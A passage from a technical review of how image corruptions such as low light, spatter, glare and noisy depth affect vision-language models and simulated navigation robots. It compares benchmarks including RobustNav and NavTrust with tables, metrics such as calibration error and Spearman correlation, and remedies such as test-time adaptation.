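| Water droplets | 69.0 | 47.2 | 53.8 | 44.2 |
| Average of all nine | 59.5 | 46.2 | 56.7 | 42.1 |

Over-exposure lowered people's scores by 24.6 points but barely affected GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.1-Pro. Water droplets were the easiest condition for people, but they lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's score more than motion blur did. Across all nine degradations, the rank correlation between the points people lost and the points a model lost is only about 0.3 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.1 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. These figures are rough because people answered only 900 questions. If those were spread evenly over the ten conditions, each human score has a margin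 of error of about ten points either way. The figures still support Saxena and colleagues' conclusion better than the severity labels do.

Low light did far more harm here than darkening did on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.1% in low light and 33.5% with no image, so low light removed 83% of the accuracy it gains from seeing a clear image. The two benchmarks don't darken images by the same amount, and questions about size and distance depend more on fine detail. A developer who relied on the MMBench result alone could badly underestimate the risk of using such a model in a dark building.

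### Physical stress in robot scenes

A clear, sharp photograph can also be difficult for a robot, for example if it has to pick up a glass cup from a crowded table. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, sort such difficulties by what causes them in the scene:

| Type of stress | Examples | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Transparent, mirror-like or very dark objects | 2,785 |
| Viewpoint | Unusual angles, tiny objects, objects cut off by the frame | 1,292 |
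| Lighting | Images that are too bright or too dark, wholly or in part | 1,753 |
| Geometry | Hidden, stacked or folded objects, and clutter | 3,327 |

Some images have more than one type. Only the lighting group closely matches the corruptions in other benchmarks. A glass cup, for example, would be hard to make out even with a perfect camera.

The benchmark has 7,183 examples. The researchers selected 2,927 from existing datasets and collected another 1,660 from the internet or with their own cameras. They made the remaining 2,596 by prompting image-editing models to add a particular difficulty, such as a patch of glare, while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Six trained annotators labelled the images and checked that the answers were still correct.

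The edited images provide the clearest evidence of harm because each has an original for comparison. On the same questions, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models and from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models. The InternVL3.5 models fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%. They retained 99% of their accuracy, compared with 62% for Qwen3.6, but they were already wrong about 90% of the time on the originals.

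The best of the 16 models scored 58.1% overall, and GPT-5.5 scored 46.2%. The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. In about half of the examples, the model has to locate an object, and when the answer is a box, it must overlap the correct one with an intersection over union of at least 0.95. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide, an otherwise perfect answer fails when it is three pixels too far to one side (97 / 103 = 0.94). GPT-5.5 passed this test 15.0% of the time, but would have passed 80.3% of the time with a threshold of 0.50. Many grippers could tolerate an error of a few pixels, so the overall score may understate how useful a model would be.

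The most harmful type of stress depended on the task. Difficult geometry was generally worst for locating objects and judging their arrangement. When choosing a plan, several models did fairly well with difficult geometry but worse with difficult materials or viewpoints. Lighting noticeably affected some models' answers about an object's state. Most images in the benchmark have no clean version, and each group contains different questions, so some of these differences may come from the questions rather than the type of stress.

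The planning results need particular caution. Qwen3-VL's largest version answered 99.8% of the planning questions correctly, compared with 64.2% for the next largest version and 57.0% for GPT-5.5. An almost perfect score on supposedly difficult images suggests that the model may have used clues in the wording or been trained on the material. Asking the questions without images, as Saxena and colleagues did, would help settle this.

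### Editing the image or retraining the model

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair difficult images before the model answered. In their method, StressDART, a VLM first identifies the main problem, such as darkness or a very small target. An image-editing model then tries to correct it, and the VLM answers using both the original and the edited image. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this raised accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. Using only the edited image gave 48.9%, so almost all of the gain came from the editing.

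The next larger version of the same model scored 49.7% without editing. Editing also took about 150 hours of computing on graphics processors. Even if that covered all 7,183 examples, each image took about 75 seconds, which is too slow for most robots. One of the two editing models used to create the difficult images also repaired them, so the method might work less well on faults from a real camera. Edits sometimes changed relevant details and turned correct answers into wrong ones.

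Identifying the degradation does little by itself to improve a model's answers. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B which degradation an image had and how severe it was, its average score rose by 0.8 points. When they asked Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to name the degradation before reasoning about the question, its score fell from 48.8% to 47.0%.

Further training had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on almost a million questions about degraded images from other rooms. Its score on degraded images rose from 42.1% to 66.1%, above the human score of 59.5%. But its score on clean images rose by about as much, from 49.1% to 73.2%, so it still scored about seven points lower on degraded images. The same program had generated the questions for both training and testing, and the model had apparently become better at this kind of question without becoming less sensitive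 to degradation.

### Driving questions and confidence

Mammen and colleagues tested five VLMs on driving questions under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. Two of the models, DriveFusionQA-4B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, were designed for driving. The corruptions' effect depended heavily on the questions. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Many of those questions also draw on knowledge of driving rules, which a bad image doesn't affect.

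On 1,117 NuScenes-QA-mini questions about objects in street scenes, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12.6 points. Fog, motion blur and lens occlusion each lowered it by less than two points. The glare is the bright blob described earlier, so this result may not carry over to real lens flare. Lens occlusion lowered Alpamayo's accuracy the most, from 50.0% to 43.6%.

The study also measured whether the models' confidence was justified, using the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups b by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

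ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the group and n is the total. A lower value is better. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a wrong one. It is 50% if the score is useless and 100% if it separates correct from wrong answers perfectly. The uncertainty score combines the spread of the model's predicted answers with an estimate of how much they depend on the image. The table gives the results on NuScenes-QA-mini for clean images and images with glare, in per cent.

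| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% on clean images to 29.5% under glare, while its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 92% on clean images and 93% under glare. A car that slowed down only when the model's confidence dropped would then not slow down in glare.

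DriveFusionQA-4B became slightly more accurate under every corruption on this set, but its uncertainty score became worse at identifying errors. Measuring only accuracy would make the model look robust. The small gain may be due to chance, since each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way.

Mammen and colleagues then tried an existing method, visual evidence augmentation, which uses the model's internal attention to highlight relevant parts of the image. Under glare, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini by 5.4 points, less than half of what the model had lost. It lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy by 2.4 points. The method usually added less than a second per question, but that delay could still matter in driving because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second.

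### Plausible answers without visual evidence

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests whether driving VLMs base their answers on the image. It has 20,498 questions and 17 settings: clean images, 15 corruptions and text alone. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), DriveBench showed that models often give plausible answers even when the image provides no proper basis for them.

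Part of the problem is that some questions can be answered correctly without the image. In one widely used set, "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about a vehicle's behaviour, so a program could get that score by always giving this answer. If a model scored 85% on clean images and gave only this answer in thick fog, it would retain 92% of its accuracy while missing every turn. Calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer and then averaging the results would expose this, as averaging over classes does for street scenes. For open-ended questions, another language model often marks the answers and may give credit to one that merely sounds reasonable.

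A fluent wrong answer from a VLM can be harder to catch than a missed detection. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its output contains no box, or a box with low confidence. This is also dangerous, because a planning program may treat the gap as free road, but the detector's confidence can reveal a problem, as it did in the test with flashing police lights. A VLM can instead generate a description of a clear road, with reasons, in the same tone it would use for a sharp image. The description may also include objects that don't exist, and a program that plans from the text has no easy way to check them.

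Zhou and colleagues found such errors when they examined the reasoning of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In one case, the model described an image as extremely dark but still concluded that a microwave was much larger than a pillow, although it could have answered "cannot tell". It had chosen the pillow when the image was clear. The darkness seems to have led it to rely on the usual sizes of such objects. These errors are most likely in unusual situations, where the common answer is wrong. The model's assumptions don't change when the camera moves, so the errors can persist over many frames, and comparing its answers over time may not reveal them.

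All five benchmarks are static tests, though some questions include several frames or camera views. The results therefore don't show whether a robot would move closer when it was unsure, notice that its plan had failed, or act on a wrong description until it collided with something. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Saxena and colleagues write that robots inherit the weaknesses of their VLMs, and that physical settings often make those weaknesses worse. This concern is reasonable, but their experiments did not include a robot.

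## RobustNav: the same corruptions in a classifier and in a simulated robot

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested corruptions in closed loop by degrading the camera images of a simulated robot as it moved through an apartment. It also tested the image classifier that processes the robot's camera images on the same kinds of corruption. The corruptions that harmed the classifier most were often not the ones that harmed the robot most, so the classifier's scores would have been a poor guide to which faults to fix first.

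### Apartments, tasks and faults

The benchmark runs in RoboTHOR, a simulator of furnished apartments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained each agent, the program that controls the robot, in 60 apartments and tested it in 15 others. At each step the agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30° or stop, and it has at most 300 steps to finish.

RobustNav uses two tasks, PointNav and ObjectNav. In PointNav, the goal is a coordinate, such as a point four metres ahead and one to the left. A simulated position sensor gives the agent the distance and direction to the goal at every step, and the agent succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. In ObjectNav, the goal is one of 12 kinds of object, such as a television or a mug. The agent has no position sensor and must stop within one metre of the object with it in view. The researchers ran 1,100 attempts at PointNav and 1,095 at ObjectNav.

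All the agents process colour images with ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed the classifier's last part, which turns image features into a label, and kept the rest fixed. They trained only the layers that turn those features into movements, by rewarding the agent for getting closer to its goal. None of the training images were corrupted.

The researchers then test the simulated robot with seven visual corruptions. Spatter, motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise come from the ImageNet-C family, and the researchers added low light, a cracked lens and a narrower field of view. The narrower view halves the camera's angle from 79° to 39.5°, which leaves about the middle 44% of the picture's width (tan 19.75° / tan 39.5°). According to the supplement by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the low light corruption only darkens each pixel and, like Yi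 and colleagues' version, adds no noise.

The benchmark also has movement faults, such as steps of the wrong length or a drift to one side. Most lowered PointNav success by six percentage points or less. The exception was a motor failure that prevents the robot from turning in one direction, which lowered success from 98.8% to 20.6% even though the robot could still face any direction by turning the other way.

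### Comparing the order of harm

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs and the success rates of the agents that use only colour (RGB) images. For corruptions with severity levels, the navigation results are for severity 5. Ranks in brackets run from 1 (least harmful) to 7 (most harmful).

| Corruption | ImageNet accuracy | PointNav success | ObjectNav success |
|---|---|---|---|
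| None | 69.76% | 98.82% | 31.05% |
| Cracked lens | 57.71% (1) | 82.07% (3) | 7.21% (5) |
| Narrower view | 45.44% (2) | 42.49% (6) | 9.77% (3) |
| Low light | 35.76% (3) | 94.36% (2) | 10.78% (1) |
| Spatter | 19.73% (4) | 33.58% (7) | 6.76% (6) |
| Motion blur | 10.11% (5) | 95.72% (1) | 10.59% (2) |
| Defocus blur | 9.39% (6) | 75.89% (4) | 5.02% (7) |
| Speckle noise | 7.79% (7) | 67.42% (5) | 9.04% (4) |

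Under motion blur, the classifier kept 14% of its clean performance, while the PointNav agent kept 97%. Speckle noise was the worst corruption for the classifier, yet the PointNav agent succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts. Spatter was the worst corruption for the PointNav agent but only the fourth worst for the classifier.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated:

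ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of corruptions and d is the difference between a corruption's two ranks. For spatter in PointNav, d is 4 − 7, or −3, so d² is 9. The seven values of d² for PointNav, in the order of the table, are 4, 16, 1, 9, 16, 4 and 4, which add up to 54. The correlation between the classifier and PointNav is therefore 1 − (6 × 54) / (7 × 48), or about 0.04. For ObjectNav, the values are 16, 1, 4, 4, 9, 1 and 9, which add up to 44 and give a correlation of about 0.21.

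Seven corruptions are too few for a precise estimate. The approximate 95% range for the PointNav figure is −0.74 to 0.77, using the same formula as for the street scenes. All the results also come from one classifier network and a small set of agents built on it.

The narrower field of view is also a problem. The camera angle of a finished photograph can't be changed, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues cropped the ImageNet pictures around the centre instead. People tend to put the main object in the middle of a photograph, so cropping may remove little that the classifier needs, but a robot with a narrow view can miss a table leg beside it. Leaving out this corruption raises the PointNav correlation to 0.31, and leaving out spatter as well raises it to 0.60, so these two corruptions account for most of the disagreement.

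The ObjectNav order is less stable because all seven success rates lie between 5% and 11%. When the researchers averaged three test runs, spatter and the cracked lens swapped places, which lowered the correlation to 0.11. The PointNav order stayed the same.

These figures are consistent with the correlation of 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for street scenes, because that study compared many models under the same set of corruptions, while the calculation here compares corruptions for a single model. A static test could help someone choose the better of two vision systems and still mislead them about whether mud or noise is more dangerous to the robot.

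### A detector on simulator images

The classifier worked on photographs and the robot on simulated rooms, which could explain some of the mismatch. A second comparison largely removes that difference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on images from AI2-THOR, the simulator RoboTHOR is based on. They scored it on the 12 kinds of object used in ObjectNav.

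| Condition | Detector score (mAP) | PointNav success | ObjectNav success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.93 | 98.82% | 31.05% |
| Spatter | 7.96 | 33.58% | 6.76% |
| Low light | 6.56 | 94.36% | 10.78% |

Spatter and low light both hurt the detector badly, and by about the same amount. In PointNav, low light lowered the robot's success rate by only 4.5 points, while spatter lowered it by 65.2. The comparison is still imperfect because the detector can't have learned the same features as the robot's ResNet-18, and because it covers only two corruptions. But the result makes it unlikely that the mismatch comes only from using photographs in one test and simulated images in the other.

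### What explains the mismatch

The position sensor is the clearest reason a PointNav agent can succeed with images that a classifier can't use. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with no camera. These agents sensed only their own movement, from which they could work out their position relative to the start. They reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings, mostly by following walls. They took longer routes than an agent with a depth camera, so their SPL was 62.9, compared with 83.0. Blind agents without memory almost never succeeded.

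High PointNav success under motion blur or low light is therefore weak evidence of good vision, and it may not predict how well robots navigate without a reliable position sensor. Zhao and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that agents with 99.6% success in ideal conditions succeeded only 0.3% of the time with realistic camera and movement noise and no position sensor. Because both conditions changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the sensor.

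A classifier also has only one image, while the navigation agent has up to 300 steps and a memory of earlier ones, so it can bump into an obstacle and try another way. The tasks require different information. An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish many breeds of dog, but a PointNav agent mainly has to find free floor and doesn't have to name anything.

Together, these differences between the tests make a mismatch unsurprising. RobustNav doesn't measure how much each contributes, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues didn't remove the position sensor or the memory separately. They also don't establish why spatter was so harmful. One conjecture is that droplets look like obstacles or hide the floor just in front of the robot. Another is that noise and blur leave the rough layout of a room visible even when they destroy the texture that a classifier uses.

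Missing information alone doesn't seem to explain the spatter result. Wijmans and colleagues' agents did far better with no camera than the RobustNav agent did with a spattered one. The comparison is rough because the simulators differ and the blind agents had 2,000 steps instead of 300. The blind agents had also learned to manage without images, while the RobustNav agent had learned to rely on them and presumably acted on what the corrupted images seemed to show.

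The order also differs for another agent. *Seeing Through Uncertainty* (Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger PointNav agent, trained on 2.5 billion images, with the five corruptions below and several others.

| Corruption | RobustNav agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 96% | 82% |
| Low light | 94% | 52% |
| Defocus blur | 76% | 70% |
| Speckle noise | 67% | 48% |
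| Spatter | 34% | 60% |

For this agent, low light was worse than spatter. Over the same five corruptions, the rank correlation is 0.5 between the two agents and 0.2 between ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the RobustNav agent. Five corruptions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the corruption settings may differ. Still, these results don't support treating spatter as the worst corruption for navigation in general.

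An agent's design can matter more than the type of corruption. Rajič (2022), in *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, tested two agents from a 2021 navigation competition. One performed well under several corruptions, which Rajič attributes to the design of its visual odometry, the component that estimates the robot's movement from successive images. The other failed under moderate and severe speckle noise.

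### Longer routes and combined faults

A single success rate hides how much the result depends on distance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues divided the PointNav attempts into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest route:

| Corruption | Up to 2.28 m | 2.29 to 4.39 m | 4.40 to 9.61 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Low light | 99.4% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Cracked lens | 94.1% | 80.1% | 70.5% |
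| Spatter | 74.9% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

A robot with a spattered lens usually reached a goal two metres away but almost never one at the other end of the apartment, so a benchmark with shorter routes would have made spatter look much milder. Low light caused a small loss on average, but it raised the failure rate on the longest routes from about 2% to 15%.

The same increase in severity level also had very different effects depending on the corruption. Between severities 3 and 5, PointNav success fell from 89.2% to 66.7% under speckle noise but only from 38.4% to 34.6% under spatter. If RobustNav kept ImageNet-C's spatter settings, severity 3 is translucent water and severity 5 is brown mud, so water on the lens reduced success nearly as much as mud did.

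Two mild faults together can also be far worse than separate tests of each would suggest. PointNav success was 95.7% with motion blur and 82.1% with a cracked lens. If the two faults had reduced success independently, success with both would have been about 79%, but it was 26.0%. With a cracked lens in low light, success was 70.2%, closer to the 78% that independent effects would give.

### How the agents failed

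Chattopadhyay and colleagues recorded the agents' actions as well as whether they succeeded. A failed movement here means that the robot ran into something, such as a wall or furniture. The table uses figures from the published version of their paper, for agents that received only colour images.

| Task and measure | Clean | Defocus blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav: failed movements per attempt | 2.6 | 14.6 | 8.6 |
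| PointNav: closest distance to the goal | 0.11 m | 0.97 m | 1.15 m |
| PointNav: stops outside the goal range | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| ObjectNav: failed movements per attempt | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| ObjectNav: closest distance to the goal | 0.79 m | 2.00 m | 1.61 m |
| ObjectNav: stops outside the goal range | 61.8% | 78.9% | 73.5% |

Under defocus blur, the PointNav robot collided more than five times as often as it did with clean images. Part of that increase may come from longer attempts, because a lost robot takes more steps and has more chances to hit something. Success rate doesn't measure collisions, so two agents with the same success rate could differ greatly in how much damage they would cause.

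PointNav agents hardly ever stopped in the wrong place, even when the images were blurred, because the position sensor showed how far away the goal was. Almost all their failures must therefore have come from running out of steps. Motion blur mostly caused detours, lowering SPL by 10 points but success by only 3.

ObjectNav agents had to recognise the goal from the image, and corruption made them worse at deciding when to stop. They stopped too early more often and also failed to stop when the object was close and in view. To measure the effect of these errors, Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the agents perfect stopping, which ended the attempt as soon as the goal was in range. This raised success by 7.1 points with clean images, by 14.0 under defocus blur and by 15.0 under speckle noise.

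Better stopping would recover only part of the success lost to defocus blur. When the robot decided for itself when to stop, blur lowered ObjectNav success from about 31% to 5%, a loss of 26 points. With perfect stopping, blur would still lower it from about 38% to 19%, a loss of 19 points. In most attempts with blur, the robot never got close enough to the object for stopping to matter.

### An uncorrupted depth sensor

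Agents that also had a measured distance for each pixel (RGB-D) were much more robust. The corruptions affected their colour images, but the depth measurements stayed free of noise and blur.

| Corruption | PointNav, RGB | PointNav, RGB-D | ObjectNav, RGB | ObjectNav, RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.82% | 98.54% | 31.05% | 35.62% |
| Low light | 94.36% | 99.45% | 10.78% | 21.64% |
| Speckle noise | 67.42% | 98.73% | 9.04% | 18.63% |
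| Spatter | 33.58% | 98.91% | 6.76% | 21.10% |
| Narrower view | 42.49% | 89.08% | 9.77% | 9.86% |

Adding depth input raised PointNav success under spatter from 33.58% to 98.91%, slightly above the clean result. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that agents with depth rely much less on colour. This makes sense for PointNav, since distances show where the floor is clear. Distances alone are less useful for telling a basketball from a bowl, and ObjectNav agents with depth still lost about 40% of their success under spatter.

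Real mud could also cover the depth sensor, especially if the sensor is beside the colour camera. Noisy depth alone lowered PointNav success from 98.5% to 85.3%. *NavTrust* (2026) tests corrupted depth in more detail.

The researchers found the same protective effect in Occupancy Anticipation, a map-building agent that won a 2020 PointNav competition. With colour alone, spatter lowered its success rate from 88.9% to 47.5% and lengthened its average attempt from 241 to 728 steps. When the agent also had ideal depth measurements, spatter did no harm. Under the competition's noisier conditions, however, the depth version's success rate fell from 65.9% to 41.6% when spatter replaced the usual image noise.

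### Altered training images and practice on site

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried several remedies on the PointNav agent that uses only colour images. The simplest was to crop and shift the training images and change their colours.

RobustNav also let the agent adapt in the corrupted apartments for about 166,000 steps without telling it whether it was succeeding. There it practised an extra task whose answers it could check itself, and the practice changed how it processed images. The task was either action prediction or rotation prediction. In action prediction, the agent compares two successive images and works out which movement came between them. In rotation prediction, it works out how far a program has turned an image. The agent also practises the extra task during its original training, so the table shows results before and after adaptation.

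| Method | Clean | Narrower view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Altered training images | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |
| Action prediction, before adapting | 98.5% | 45.7% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 20.4% |
| Action prediction, after adapting | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Rotation prediction, before adapting | 98.7% | 45.0% | 32.2% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
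| Rotation prediction, after adapting | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Fine-tuning with rewards | – | 72.9% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 91.8% |

Altering the training images raised success most under the narrower view, by 29 points. The alterations included cropping, which has a similar effect to narrowing the view, so this result fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training helps most with corruptions similar to its alterations. None of the alterations resembled spatter, and success under spatter fell by almost 10 points.

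Adapting by action prediction made every result worse. It lowered success in clean apartments from 98.5% to 37.3%, so a robot that adapts when nothing is wrong could navigate worse. Rotation prediction raised success under spatter to 61.1%, the best result without rewards. With a cracked lens, however, it left the agent 22 points worse than standard training did.

The last row gives an upper reference point for what adaptation might achieve. The agent received rewards for progress towards the goal in the corrupted apartments, and a robot in a customer's home normally wouldn't have such rewards. Success under spatter rose to 91.8%. This suggests that the corrupted images still contain enough information to navigate, although the agent may also have become familiar with the apartments.

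The practice also takes time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that 166,000 steps could take a real robot up to 2.4 days, which is much longer than it would take to clean a dirty lens.

### Adapting at every step

FEP-Nav, a method by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, adapts without practice or rewards. It updates the batch normalisation values that Schneider and colleagues also adjusted for ImageNet-C, but does so for every new image. The best version calculates these values from the current image alone. A second network, trained only on clean images, then reconstructs a cleaner picture from the adjusted features, and the agent uses that picture to navigate.

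The table gives PointNav success. The unadapted agent is the larger agent described above, modified to use batch normalisation. "Normalisation only" keeps a running average and doesn't reconstruct the image.

| Corruption | Unadapted | Normalisation only | FEP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 67% | 94% | 94% |
| Low light | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Spatter | 71% | 93% | 96% |
| Rain | 23% | 83% | 89% |
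| Defocus blur | 75% | 92% | 83% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Randomly darkened frames | 91% | 76% | 97% |
| Average of clean images and all eight corruptions | 73% | 89% | 92% |

Most of the gain came from normalisation. The running average did better on both kinds of blur, but it made the agent perform worse when about half the frames, chosen at random, were dark, probably because an average of bright and dark images fits neither. A robot that passes in and out of shadow could have the same problem.

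Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also tested methods that retrain parts of the network during navigation. They had to reset three of these methods before every attempt, because changes that built up over many attempts eventually ruined the agent. The damage from action prediction in RobustNav may have a similar cause. *Turning Adaptation into Assets* (2026), a paper on robots that follow written directions, identifies the opposite drawback, that existing methods treat each adaptation separately and don't accumulate knowledge the robot could reuse.

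Other researchers try to make the agent robust before it is deployed. *Regularized Denoising Masked Visual Pretraining for Robust Embodied PointGoal Navigation* trains the vision network to restore noisy images with parts missing and reports competitive results on RobustNav.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also tested FEP-Nav with real corruption by putting dirt on a drone's camera and having the drone fly around a suitcase less than about a metre in front of it. With FEP-Nav, the drone succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts, while normalisation alone barely improved on the unadapted agent. With so few attempts, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The drone was too small to carry the necessary computer, so a ground station did the processing.

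## NavTrust: navigation with colour, depth and a real robot

RobustNav's agents could navigate with a spattered camera when they also had a depth sensor, but the simulator did not corrupt their depth measurements. *NavTrust* is a benchmark that corrupts both colour and depth. One of its agents performed almost as well with poor colour images as with clean ones, but never reached its goal with noisy depth. The developers also tested two agents on a real robot, but published too few details for the test to confirm the simulated results.

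### Seven agents and two tasks

The benchmark tests seven existing agents in Habitat, a simulator of scanned buildings. ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written directions, while VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL search for a named kind of object. The directions come from two collections, Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-across-Room (RxR), and those in RxR are longer and more detailed. A separate set of tests changes the directions, for example by rewording them, masking words or adding misleading phrases.

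NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only colour images, while the other four agents also use depth. ETPNav builds a map of places and the routes between them. VLFM and L3MVN map free floor and obstacles, then choose which frontier to explore next. A frontier is an edge where known free floor meets unexplored space.

### Eight faults in the colour image

| Corruption | How the program makes it |
|---|---|
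| Motion blur | Applies a uniform blur kernel and blends the result with the sharp original |
| Low light | Darkens the image with a gradient, so some parts are darker than others |
| Low light with noise | Adds simulated sensor noise to the darkened image |
| Spatter | Lays random blobs over the image |
| Flare | Adds a round gradient with a random centre |
| Defocus | Applies a Gaussian blur of random width |
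| Foreign object | Puts a black disc at the centre of the image |
| Black-out | Replaces whole frames with black ones, with a fixed probability |

Noisy low light is the most carefully modelled of these corruptions. It combines photon noise, read noise, banding across rows and rounding error, much as Wei and colleagues' camera model does. This is a useful addition because RobustNav's low light only darkened the image. Testing low light with and without noise also helps to separate the effects of darkness and noise.

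The other corruptions are simpler. Blending the motion-blurred image with the original leaves faint sharp outlines that a real blurred frame wouldn't have, and the flare has no streaks or ghosts. The black disc always covers the middle of the view, so the test doesn't show what happens when an object blocks the view of the floor ahead or one side of a doorway.

Severity runs from 0 to 1. The developers used 0.6 for R2R and 0.5 for RxR and the object searches.

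### The retention score

The main measure of robustness is the Performance Retention Score (PRS), which averages an agent's retention over K corruptions:

PRS = (1/K) · Σₖ mₖ / m₀

Here mₖ is the agent's success rate or SPL under corruption k, and m₀ is the same measure on clean inputs. After retraining with the strongest method described below, ETPNav's success rates under the eight colour corruptions were 66, 62, 60, 55, 63, 62, 62 and 57%, which average 60.9%. Its success rate on clean inputs was 65%, so its score is 60.9 / 65, or 0.94.

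VLFM also had a retention score of 0.94 on the colour corruptions, without retraining. Its clean success rate was 50%, so it succeeded about 47% of the time on average under those corruptions, while the other agent with the same score succeeded in three attempts out of five. NavTrust also reports the absolute success rates, and warns that the retention score is not very informative for agents that hardly ever succeed.

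### Poor colour images

Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success by only about 6 to 7 percentage points on average. Spatter had been the worst corruption for RobustNav's colour-only PointNav agent, but that test used the highest severity.

Lost frames and noisy low light reduced success much more. Black-out lowered it by 22 points for NaVid, 25 for Uni-NaVid and 27 for PSL, the three agents without depth. ETPNav lost 15 points and L3MVN none. Noisy low light lowered NaVid's success by 29 points on R2R and PSL's by 31. The foreign object lowered success by about 13 points each for NaVid and Uni-NaVid and by 28 for PSL.

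Lost frames can do less harm than this. *TTA-Nav* (Piriyajitakonkij, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the FEP-Nav study, turned about 85% of a PointNav agent's frames black. The agent still succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 98% on clean images. It had a position sensor, like RobustNav's PointNav agents. NaVid and Uni-NaVid don't have one, so they must find the places in their directions by sight.

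*NavTrust* states that agents usually take longer routes under corruption even when they succeed, but its scores don't support this for every agent. Longer routes should make SPL fall further than the success rate. Uni-NaVid retained 0.64 of both measures on RxR, and NaVid retained 0.62 of its success rate and 0.64 of its SPL. These agents failed more often, but their successful routes were about as efficient as before, possibly because the routes that still succeeded were mostly short and easy.

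### Four faults in the depth measurements

Each of the four depth corruptions imitates a known weakness of indoor depth cameras. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each measured distance. Missing data removes measurements, as happens with glass and mirrors. Quantization rounds distances to coarse steps, which can hide small obstacles. If a program stored a range of 5 metres in 16 steps, each step would be about 31 centimetres.

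The fourth corruption, multipath, affects time-of-flight sensors, which send out light and measure how long it takes to return:

d = c · t / 2

Here d is the distance, c the speed of light and t the time. Near a corner, some of the light bounces off a second surface before it returns. If the detour adds 40 centimetres to the light's path, the sensor overestimates the distance by up to 20 centimetres.

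The table shows success rates for the four agents that use depth. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from those agents' overall depth retention of 0.87.

| Agent | Clean | Gaussian noise | Missing data | Multipath | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav (RxR) | 56% | 53% | 37% | 53% | about 52% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | about 44% | 47% | 51% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
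| VLFM | 50% | 0% | above 25% | 27% | 49% |

VLFM was the most robust agent under colour corruption and the least robust under Gaussian depth noise, a common fault that stops it completely. Its average retention over all four depth corruptions doesn't reveal this failure. The average is still between about 0.5 and 0.6 because it includes quantization, which barely affected VLFM.

*ERA* (2026) offers a likely explanation for the collapse of VLFM and L3MVN. When its experiments replaced the depth sensor with distances estimated from a colour image, VLFM ran out of frontiers to explore, and L3MVN often found no path to the place it had chosen. Errors in the estimated depth put false obstacles on the map, and VLFM never removes obstacles from its map.

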